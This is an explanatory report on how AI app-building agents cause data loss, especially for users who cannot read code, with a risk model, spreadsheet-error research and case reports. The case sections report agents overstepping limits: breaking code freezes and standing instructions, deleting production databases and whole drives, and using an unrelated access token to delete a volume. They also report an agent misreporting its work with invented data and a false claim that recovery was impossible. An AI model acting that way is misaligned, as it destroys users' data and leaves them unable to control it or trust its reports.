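# Data loss among non-programmers who build apps with AI agents

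## What app-building agents do, who uses them and where the data is kept

An app-building agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software from instructions in ordinary language. Replit, Lovable and Bolt are well-known platforms that offer one. The owner of a small shop can describe a customer list in a few sentences, have the agent build it in a web browser and put it online with real customers' details, without reading any code. The same agent may also be able to delete the list, as an agent on Replit did to one company's live database in July 2025. A programmer can check what the agent is about to do and stop it. A non-programmer, meaning someone who cannot read the code or commands well enough to judge them, has to rely on what appears on screen, the agent's own account of its work and the platform's safeguards. Whether non-programmers lose more data as a result, and which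 protections work for them, depends partly on how these platforms work and where they keep the data.

### From an instruction to a published app

The user describes in a chat window what the app is for and what it should keep track of. The agent writes the code, runs it and shows the result. The user tests the app and reports what is wrong or missing, and the agent tries again. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical staff with little or no programming experience, describes this as a repeating cycle of prompting, testing and correcting. It recommends small, specific requests, because vague, sweeping ones can change parts of the app that the user never mentioned. When the app seems ready, the user publishes it at a web address where other people can use it.

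Someone who builds an app with a general chatbot has to copy the code into another program to run it. Ong and colleagues explain that platforms such as Lovable and Replit combine the editor, the chat and the running app, and build both the part people see and the part behind it, including the database. Replit also supplies the cloud infrastructure that runs the finished product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Because beginners don't have to set up the database themselves, they may not know it exists.

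Programmers use AI agents too, but many of them see more of the work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding agents into six levels according to what the human still approves. In the middle of the scale, the agent proposes edits and the human accepts or rejects each set as a code diff, which shows the lines removed and added. One level up, the agent also runs commands, such as installing a package or deleting a table, and the human approves either each command or only the risky ones. Higher still, the agent plans, builds and tests without step-by-step approval, and the human judges only the finished outcome, such as a deployed app. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same agent can operate at several of them.

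Newer products move users further up this scale. With Missions, which Replit (2026) launched in November, the user sets a goal and a budget, and a group of agents does the planning, building and testing. In the company's own example, agents built an internal monitoring system in two days within a budget of $3,000.

### One request, followed through

Suppose the shop owner's customer list runs on Replit, and the owner types: add a phone number to each customer.

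The agent has to change both the code and the database. It edits the code so that the customer page shows a box for the number and saves what people type there. The database keeps customers in a table like a spreadsheet, with a row for each person and a column for each kind of fact, so the agent also has to add a column for the number. Changing the structure of a database in this way is called a schema change. The agent makes the change in the development database, a separate database for building and testing. The real customers are in the production database, which serves the live app. Replit's *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the production database, although for most apps it can read an up-to-date copy.

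The owner sees a reply in the chat and a new box on the page. The changed code and table are in other panels, which the owner does not need to open.

When the app is published, Replit compares the structure of the development and production databases and applies the differences to the production one. This adds the new column but does not copy the test customers. If a change could remove data, the publishing screen flags it and waits for the owner's approval.

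Adding a new column does no harm, since existing customers just get an empty phone field. But if the table already had a "contact" column containing both phone numbers and email addresses, the agent might have renamed it "phone" instead. The new box on the test page would look the same either way. A comparison of the two structures would show one column gone and another added, just as if the agent had deleted the old column and created a new one. Replit therefore asks whether the change was a rename, and if the owner does not confirm that it was, the publishing step drops the old column and all its data.

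Other versions of the request carry different risks, and Replit lists several of them among the changes that need care. A rule that no two customers may share a phone number will conflict with existing records if a couple gave the same landline. Converting a text column to a numeric one can fail if an entry contains words or spaces, and if it succeeds, it removes the leading zero from any phone number that has one. Replit offers a temporary copy of the live app for trying such changes first, which helps owners who think to check existing customers' records as well as the new field.

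Some Replit users have run live apps without knowing which database held their data. In a thread on Replit's forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a self-described newcomer with a live app asked whether the next update would overwrite the production data. The first person to reply called this a "deep-rooted challenge", because Replit did not then directly support separate databases for building and for live use. When Replit began to introduce separate databases, another user opened a thread called *Development Database?* after finding that label on a database full of real users' data and seeing no production database. Two posts cannot show how common the confusion was, and the platform has changed since.

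How an app looks is a weak guide to how well it works. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) had members of the public rate apps that Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio had generated from the same 96 descriptions. They report a persistent gap between visual polish and functional reliability. When raters saw one app at a time, the three platforms scored almost identically for clarity, between 3.92 and 3.96 out of 5. Clear preferences emerged only when people compared two apps side by side, which someone building a single app can't do. The raters judged ease of use, looks and trust, but did not test whether stored data survived a change, so the study bears on data loss only indirectly. Lovable also seems to see a gap in how well people understand the software they build. In September 2026, it announced on its blog that it had bought a company called Sutro to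 make how software works understandable to the people building with it.

### What can go missing, and what brings it back

An app is made of several things that can disappear separately.

| What can be lost | In the shop's app | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The page that shows phone numbers | Return to a checkpoint |
| Database rows | The customers and their numbers | Point-in-time restore, or a backup |
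| Database structure | The phone column itself | The same restore; adding the column again brings it back empty |
| Uploaded files | Photos or signed forms from customers | A separate copy of the files, if one exists |

A checkpoint is a saved state of the project. The platform usually makes checkpoints automatically as the agent works, and going back to one is called a rollback. A backup is a complete copy of the database from one moment, such as last midnight. A point-in-time restore uses a continuous history of changes to return the database to any moment within the retention window, which is how long the platform keeps that history. On Replit the window is seven days unless the user changes it. Platforms differ in which of these recovery methods they offer and which they switch on by default. A loss is permanent when no available restore or backup brings the data back.

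Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* compares checkpoints to save points in a video game, but a checkpoint may not restore everything the way a save point does. Code changes when the agent edits it, but the platform stores live data elsewhere, and that data changes all day as customers place orders and correct their addresses. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that a rollback returns the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory to their earlier state, but never changes the production database. At Vybe, another app builder, restoring a checkpoint brings back the code but leaves the database and the published app as they were, so a table the agent created by mistake is still there.

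A single button can trigger separate operations on an app's code and its database. According to a 2025 description by Neon, a database company whose technology Replit has used, when a user previewed an old checkpoint, Replit loaded the saved version of the code and requested a copy of the database from the same moment. What a rollback restores can also change over time. According to a June 2026 version of the *Checkpoints and rollbacks* page, a rollback excludes the development database unless the user ticks a box, but according to the newer *Data recovery* page, the database is included. Someone who learned the older rule could now lose test data they meant to keep.

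Restoring a live database can overwrite newer data. Suppose publishing dropped the old contact column on Monday and the owner notices on Thursday. Restoring the database to Monday morning brings the column back, but Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database and can replace newer data. The orders from Monday to Thursday disappear unless somebody saves them first. The restored database may also no longer match the code, which now uses a column called "phone". To return both to the same moment, the owner has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. Many apps keep uploaded files in a separate store and record only their location in the database, so a restored customer record can point to a photo that no longer exists.

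Data loss means that the owner no longer has the data, whether or not anyone else does. In a data leak, which researchers have studied far more, outsiders can see or copy data that the owner still has. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports an audit of 200 live apps that AI agents had written almost entirely, and 91% of them had at least one security weakness. One was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. A backup would not have protected those customers, and stricter access rules for visitors would not restore a dropped database column. Some weaknesses let an intruder delete data as well as read it, but the 91% does not measure how often people lose data.

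### Vibe coding and the people who do it

This way of making software is usually called vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term in February 2025 for a style of programming in which the developer accepts what the AI writes with little inspection. Karpathy is an expert programmer and had throwaway weekend projects in mind. The term soon spread to almost any software that people make by talking to an AI, and Collins Dictionary chose it as its word of the year for 2025. Jha and colleagues now use it both for professionals who work with agents in their own editors and for non-programmers on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. The difference between these groups matters for data loss because an expert like Karpathy can go back and read the code when something breaks, while many of the newer users can't read code.

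It is hard to say how many non-programmers use these agents, because nearly all the figures come from the companies, which sell subscriptions and raise money on the strength of their growth. *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (The Twenty Minute VC, 2026), the notes to an interview with Replit's chief executive, reports that Replit has over 50 million registered users. Registered users include people who signed up once and never returned. *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that they also include students, teachers and engineers. The total therefore gives little indication of how many cannot program. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026), an engineering post, puts the number of projects on the platform in the hundreds of millions.

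Lovable's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company was "closing in on 8 million users" (Çıtak, 2025, *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*). The company had reported 2.3 million active users in July, but the two counts may not be comparable. Users were building 100,000 new products a day in November. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna (2026), who runs growth at the company, reported 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion monthly visits to apps built with Lovable.

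Most projects probably never hold data that anyone would miss. Deng and colleagues found that about 11% of the 8,695 open-source web apps in their collection were publicly deployed, though apps with public code may not be typical. Even a small share of such totals is still a great many live apps, and some do serious work. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) lists customer databases, inventory systems and staff management tools among the things people make. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, the company also says that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue, use its product, often after employees found it themselves. The data at risk may then belong to an employer whose technical staff had no part in setting up the app.

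The best available figure for the share of non-programmers comes from the same Lovable report, which draws on usage records and a user survey from May 2026. According to the report, 80% of the people building on the platform are in "self-identified non-technical roles". The Next Web pointed out that the data is self-reported and unaudited, and the company has an interest in showing that anyone can use its product. The figure also classifies people by job, so it may include designers and founders who read code well and exclude the many people in technical roles who have never had to repair a database.

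## Why a user who cannot read code may lose more data, and why not

Agents can make the same mistake in two people's apps, and only one of the owners may lose data for good. The other may have stopped the action in time, or had a backup that worked. A simple formula separates the steps that lead to a permanent loss:

Expected loss = n × a × (1 − b) × (1 − r) × v

| Term | Meaning | In the shop's app |
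|---|---|---|
| n | Number of agent actions that touch live data | Changes to the real customer table in a year |
| a | Share of those actions that would be destructive, deleting or overwriting data the user wanted to keep | Dropping the old contact column |
| b | Share of destructive actions that a person or an automatic check stops in time | The owner tells Replit that the change was a rename |
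| r | Share of the damage that the owner recovers | A restore brings back most of the phone numbers |
| v | Value of the data in one destructive action | The cost of collecting the numbers again |

The frequency, or the number of destructive actions that go through, is n × a × (1 − b). The severity, or the permanent loss from each of them, is (1 − r) × v. A user can therefore have more accidents than someone else and still lose less if each accident is less severe.

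### An example with imaginary numbers

Suppose agents attempt ten destructive actions for a programmer and ten for a non-programmer, and each action threatens equally valuable data. All figures below are hypothetical.

| | Programmer | Non-programmer | Same non-programmer, better platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attempts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stopped in time | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Carried out | 4 | 8 | 8 |
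| Share recovered | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Permanent losses | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

On the ordinary platform, the non-programmer permanently loses ten times as much as the programmer. The non-programmer lets more actions through, which doubles the loss. Recovery multiplies it by another five, because half of the non-programmer's damage is permanent, compared with a tenth of the programmer's. A platform that restores 95% closes the gap, although the non-programmer still has twice as many accidents. The formula leaves out the disruption these accidents cause, such as the sales a shop misses while its customer list is unavailable.

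A restore also requires the owner to notice the loss within the retention window, so r is roughly the share of losses noticed in time multiplied by the share of those that the platform can restore. If the user in the last column notices only 80% of losses in time, r falls from 95% to 76%, and permanent losses rise from 0.4 to about 1.9.

r has to measure the share of the damage that is recovered, not the share of accidents that end in full recovery, because the two can differ widely. If one action destroys a single record and another destroys 99, and a backup restores only the single record, half of the accidents end in full recovery but the owner has lost 99 of the 100 records. The distinction matters most when an agent can delete a large database along with its backups.

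### How a non-programmer could lose more

Each new request gives the agent another chance to change the data, so n rises when a fault takes many attempts to fix. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed coding sessions in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat as prompts. A programmer might have found the cause sooner. If the app has only one database, any of 31 such attempts could change customers' records, but if the agent works on a separate development database, they only waste time.

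Vague instructions can make data loss more likely. "Clean up the customer list" might mean merging duplicates, removing test entries or deleting people who have not ordered for years. A programmer is more likely to name the table and say which rows must stay. An owner who doesn't know that there are two databases can't say which one to change. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a collection of incidents, includes 25 in which an agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. Precise instructions don't always prevent loss, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

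Being unable to read code is most clearly a disadvantage when an agent shows an approval prompt, as some do, asking the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The prompt may contain a command in SQL, the usual language for working with databases. A SQL command that changes one customer's record can differ from one that changes every customer's record only by a short condition at the end, and a non-programmer may not notice the difference. Plain language does not solve the whole problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

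Programmers at least know which agent actions to look out for. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give agents. The practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and more reluctant to allow destructive actions or anything outside the task. A non-programmer may be just as reluctant to lose data, but may not recognise the destructive actions they need to refuse.

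After the damage, r depends on what the owner has kept and how soon they look. A programmer may have the code in a separate version history and know how to export the database. A non-programmer with no copy elsewhere has only what the platform keeps, and a recovery feature does not always recover everything. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) found that only 19 of 128 public reports of people using agents' recovery mechanisms described a full recovery. People who had trouble may be more likely to post, so the proportion is probably not typical of all recoveries.

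Late discovery makes this worse. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm only later in 10% of the reports that showed when they noticed it. A shop owner who looks only at the app's pages, not its tables, may not realise that phone numbers are missing until they need to call a customer.

The data can also be worth more than its owner realises. If a shop owner types a paper address book into an app and throws the book away, the app's database becomes the only copy of those addresses.

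### Why the losses could be smaller

Many apps built by non-programmers are small. The shop owner's database holds a few hundred names, while a professional's agent may work on one that serves thousands of customers. In the imaginary example, if each of the programmer's accidents involved data worth ten times as much, the programmer's loss would rise from 0.4 to 4, the same as the non-programmer's loss on the ordinary platform.

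Professionals also tend to have more credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program into other systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that, during a long session, tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran. A shop owner's agent could not do that much damage because it has no keys to such a cluster.

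A hosted platform further limits what an agent can reach. Coding agents that run on a programmer's own computer can often open whatever the programmer can open. In 29% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify by reach, the harm extended to system files or to the user's files outside the project. An agent that works inside a browser-based platform normally has no access to the owner's hard drive. But the platform may hold the only copy of the app's data, so this limit protects the owner's personal files better than it protects data stored in the app, such as customer records.

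Non-programmers may also trigger fewer agent actions with each request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five agent actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. If the number of destructive attempts in the example fell proportionally, the non-programmer's permanent losses would drop from 4 to about 1.7, still four times the programmer's. But novices may send more prompts, and the figures count every kind of action, including many that never touch live data.

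In that analysis, an "expert" is someone who understands the task, whether or not they can code. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it breaks one. A shop owner who knows the customers well might likewise notice that a list is missing names. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related occupations succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 29% for everyone else. This gap is small, but the analysis did not measure data loss, and a session can succeed at its task and still delete data.

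The strongest reason to doubt that being able to read code protects programmers is that many of them let the agent act without asking. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some of these users are not programmers, but software-related occupations are the largest group among those whose work the company could identify. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic finding that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it.

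Many programmers who review code carefully still approve agents' actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action this way. An action can delete data without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal the loss. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

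When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into a coding session, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid professional testers stopped it. If the programmer in the example stopped only two attempts in ten, like the non-programmer, their permanent losses would double to 0.8, and the remaining difference between the two would come entirely from recovery.

### What research on spreadsheets found

People without programming training were making software long before AI agents, mostly in spreadsheets. Researchers call this end-user programming. *The state of the art in end-user software engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines it by purpose. End-user programmers write programs mainly for their own use, while professionals write them for others. The difference is one of degree, and an app that a shop's customers use every day is closer to professional software, whatever its maker's training.

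The survey describes professionals' testing as "cautious" and end users' as "overconfident". In the spreadsheet studies it covers, people misjudged whether a value was correct 5% to 23% of the time, and they were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Seeing results immediately, with no sign of whether they were correct, made people more overconfident. An app builder's preview gives the same kind of feedback.

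To explain why people skip checks, Ko and colleagues draw on a model in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit they expect, rather than blaming laziness. Testing takes time and may find no problems. Backups involve a similar trade-off, and an owner who has never lost data may reasonably underestimate their value.

The first experiment in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) measured overconfidence among 35 business students who each built a small financial forecast alone. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. When students worked in groups of three, 27% of the spreadsheets contained errors. Most people who build an app by chatting with an agent have no colleagues to catch their mistakes. Panko also points out that skipping checks is self-reinforcing, because it saves time and usually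 has no visible consequence.

Professionals make mistakes too. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies. In four large collections of industrial software, the rate was between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code. If each cell independently had a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a calculation that depended on 25 cells would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Detailed inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

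Professional software differed from spreadsheets largely in how much it was checked. According to Panko's earlier paper, software projects usually spent about a third of their effort on finding and correcting errors after development, while organisations rarely required anyone to test a spreadsheet. Companies use teams of inspectors because a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in software. A programmer who works alone with an agent loses much of that protection.

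Experience helps less than one might expect. The studies Panko reviews commonly found that inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. In one study, people with spreadsheet experience inspected spreadsheets faster but were no better at finding errors. The imaginary example uses the same two-to-one ratio, with the non-programmer missing eight destructive actions and the programmer missing four. The real gap could be wider, because the novices in these studies were new to a task they could do, whereas a non-programmer may not understand the command at all.

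The comparison with spreadsheets has limits. A spreadsheet user writes the formulas, and a faulty formula usually gives a wrong total but leaves the original figures in place, so correcting the formula also corrects the total. An app-building agent chooses its own commands, and one of them can delete the original figures. Spreadsheet research therefore gives some idea of how often people overlook mistakes, but not of how often agents destroy data or how much of it users recover.

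## Case reports: what happened when agents deleted live data

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software company founders. Lemkin posted on X throughout the project, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there.

### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin was building an app to match company founders with executives, according to SaaStr's later account of the project, *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*. The first week went well. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 17 July, his seventh day, he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". By then he had run up more than $600 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. The next day he complained that the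 agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. On Replit, the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing on the platform enforced it. The heise online article *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent had a file of standing instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first.

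When Lemkin returned to the project, the agent reported that "the database appears empty". The same message, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, suggested that something had cleared the data since his last session. The agent then admitted that it had run "npm run db:push", a command that typically changes a database's structure to match the code. According to SaaStr, the database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

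The agent said it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database. That is hard to take at face value, because the database would have had to be empty before the command that emptied it. According to SaaStr, some queries came back empty and the agent then ran destructive commands on data that was still there. Outsiders can't check either account because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. But Masad confirmed in a 20 July post, reproduced by SFist, that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

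The agent could delete live data because Replit then used a single database for both building and running the app. SaaStr admits that this had never occurred to the team.

Lemkin then asked the agent whether he could recover the records. It replied that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Both statements were false. On 19 July, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. Hackaday's article repeated the agent's false claim as fact.

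Masad offered a refund, promised a review of what had gone wrong and announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases. The same day, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze, seconds after he had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

Little data seems to have been permanently lost. According to heise online, Lemkin described the app as a demo that contained real data, and put the loss at about 100 hours of work.

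### A software executive who does not write code

Press reports disagree about Lemkin's technical background. Fortune called him a software engineer, while The Stack and SFist called him an investor. CXOTalk's *Jason Lemkin, SaaStr* describes him as a venture capitalist who co-founded and ran EchoSign, an electronic signature service. A profile by the company Attention lists a law degree and several jobs in business development, but no engineering post. On SaaStr's website, Lemkin describes building more than ten apps "without writing a line of traditional code".

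He may be able to read some code, but he wrote that he couldn't work out why things broke in this first app. When it came to data loss, he was closer to the shop owner than to a professional programmer, though he knew far more about software than most shop owners. He knew, for example, that test data and live data belong in separate places, and had assumed that Replit separated them.

After the agent deleted the data, Lemkin relied on it to tell him whether the deletion could be undone. A programmer might have inspected the database directly or looked for a backup before believing the reply. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how often AI systems state falsehoods, the same things would still have happened, but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone.

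In his later SaaStr guide, he therefore tells people to test everything themselves, whatever the agent reports, and to learn the rollback system particularly well. He thinks anyone building actively who rolls back less than once a day is probably not making the best use of the platform. Rolling back often gives users practice before they need it, but those who practise only on code will not find out whether a rollback also restores live data.

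### Other reports, and how little they reveal about skill

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, and advertised it to hobbyists as well as professional developers. Later that month, in the clearest case involving a non-programmer, it erased the entire D: drive of a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the photographer, who gave his name as Tassos M, says he is not a developer and knows only a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages.

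Tassos wanted a program that would sort his photos into folders by rating. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. When the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files, it ran the command on the top level of the drive instead of the project folder. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he could not recover the files from the drive. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, records an "irreversible data loss", but Tassos had copies of most of the files on another drive.

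He accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool, but argued that its maker was also at fault for having no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

A second Antigravity user lost a C: drive in July 2026. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user describes using the agent for months to download scientific journals for historical research. After a minor download error, the user told it to delete that session's working folders and start again. The agent later attributed the loss to a deletion command that ended in a single backslash, which Windows interprets as the top of the drive. The user also mentions months of work on source code, so they may have been a programmer.

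The user's account changed during the thread. In the first post, the user blamed default settings that let the agent run commands without supervision, and listed decades of "unrecoverable" personal files. In a later post, the user said the agent had asked for permission so often that they got used to clicking "approve", and that they had recovered most of the files from cloud copies. The first post alone therefore overstates the loss and may blame the wrong safeguard.

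Reports from people who build apps on hosted platforms are closer to the shop owner's situation, but they often omit the details researchers most want. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user reports that the agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. Support had not resolved the ticket after 24 hours, and the user feared that the retention window would close first.

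One commenter asked whether the app was using its development database for live customers. Another blamed vague prompting and suggested a point-in-time restore, which may have been available all along without help from support. The thread does not record whether the user could program, how the deletion came to light or whether the data was recovered.

In a second Replit thread, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent discovered the loss itself. The user had asked for a change that involved creating another database. Afterwards the agent reported that every table was empty, including the users table, to which it had since added a default entry. The user had copies elsewhere and could redo whatever was lost, but learned that Replit kept a restore history only when somebody mentioned it in a reply. This user's skill is also unknown.

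In another case, described in *Critical Bug Report*, the user guitarfire was using Antigravity with a 2026 model to fix an administrator's login to an app in its test phase. According to the agent's explanation, it deleted all the tables and data while trying to reset the password. guitarfire had to rebuild the data by hand, which was manageable because the app had only a few active clients. guitarfire admitted to not watching closely enough. Another user replied that the real "bug" was giving an AI enough access to delete anything in the database.

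An agent's decision may not have caused every loss. In *Urgent : google ai studio deletes all my app files repeatedly*, Obai_Shawky reports that Google's app builder emptied the project after every prompt, sometimes removing more than 70 files. Restoring an older version brought the files back only until the next prompt. Other users reported the same problem. Some suspected a faulty server region, and others suspected that their apps had grown too large for the platform's memory. If they were right, no wording of the prompt would have prevented the deletions.

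Obai_Shawky also reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database. After a message from a Google employee, the database seemed to be back, but the agent had connected to a different live project and created a new database there. The original was still missing. An owner who checks only that the app loads and shows a database could make the same mistake and stop looking for a backup.

Some complaints resemble reports of data loss but describe other problems. In *My First weeks experiences of using Base44 as a no-code user*, Chip describes relying on a platform that promises to require no coding. Within a week, Chip had used about 95% of a month's credits, mostly on repairing features that the agent had broken. Chip also complained of inconsistent database updates and of having no reliable way to return to a working version. Chip would have been poorly placed to recover from a deletion,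 but did not report one.

### An expert loses a course platform

Claude Code, the agent Alexey Grigorev was using, destroyed his course platform with Terraform, a tool he teaches. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, describes him as a former Java developer who has worked in machine learning for over a decade.

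Terraform builds and removes cloud systems based on a written description. It records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything listed there. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a timeline of the evening of 26 February 2026, when he was setting up a new website on a new laptop.

1. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He combined them, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
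2. The state file was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no record of any existing systems and began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new items and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's list now described the real course platform.
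5. The agent proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

Grigorev discovered the deletion when the course website stopped loading. The database had held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He told Rootly he was calm at first because he knew that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, made a backup every night. But deleting the database had also deleted those backups, which he had not expected.

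He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and a support engineer found a copy that he could not see from his own account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev gave a broader explanation, that he had switched off permission checks, relied on backups without fully testing a restore and delegated commands he should have reviewed. "This incident was my fault", he wrote. He has since stopped agents from running Terraform commands and set up separate backups and a daily restore test.

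His expertise helped him stop the first mistake, because he knew roughly how many items Terraform should create. A shop owner would not have known this. But he allowed the far more destructive command because he had a sensible but outdated idea of what it would delete. He told Rootly that he was probably still overconfident about his skill with Terraform.

### PocketOS and the argument over blame

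PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of the company's production database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

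The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, along with the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

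Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data again. Many readers will know the case as a loss of three months of data because Crane wrote his post before the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own.

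Crane blamed the two suppliers. Cursor had advertised protection against destructive actions, but the agent had ignored both Cursor's rules and the project's own. Railway had accepted a deletion command without asking for confirmation. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type*, reports a backlash in which much of the public blamed Crane instead. Boran (2026) quotes the most widely shared response, that the disaster was "100% this guy's fault", and thought it harsh but "not entirely wrong".

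The critics have a point, since a powerful token was in a file that the agent could read and the company had no recent backup outside the volume. But Railway's account supports much of Crane's complaint. Users could undo deletions made through the dashboard for 48 hours, while deletions made through the interface that programs use took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that interface after the incident.

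Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens did exist, including some limited to a single project and environment, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, a more careful user could have prevented the loss by picking a narrower token, though a non-programmer might not know what a token is. The 48-hour delay protects both kinds of user, provided that someone notices the deletion in time.

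### What separates the skilled from the unskilled

| Case | User's skill | What disappeared | Who noticed | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Software executive who does not write code | Records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent reported an empty database when Lemkin returned | A rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| Paying customer on Replit, undated | Unknown | A customer's database, twice | Unknown | Unknown |
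| New database on Replit, undated | Unknown | The contents of every table | The agent | The user's own copies |
| Antigravity, D: drive, November 2025 | Photographer who knows a little web code | A whole drive | The user | Copies of most files on another drive |
| Antigravity, C: drive, July 2026 | Researcher, programming skill unclear | Windows and personal files | The user, when the computer froze | Cloud copies of most files |
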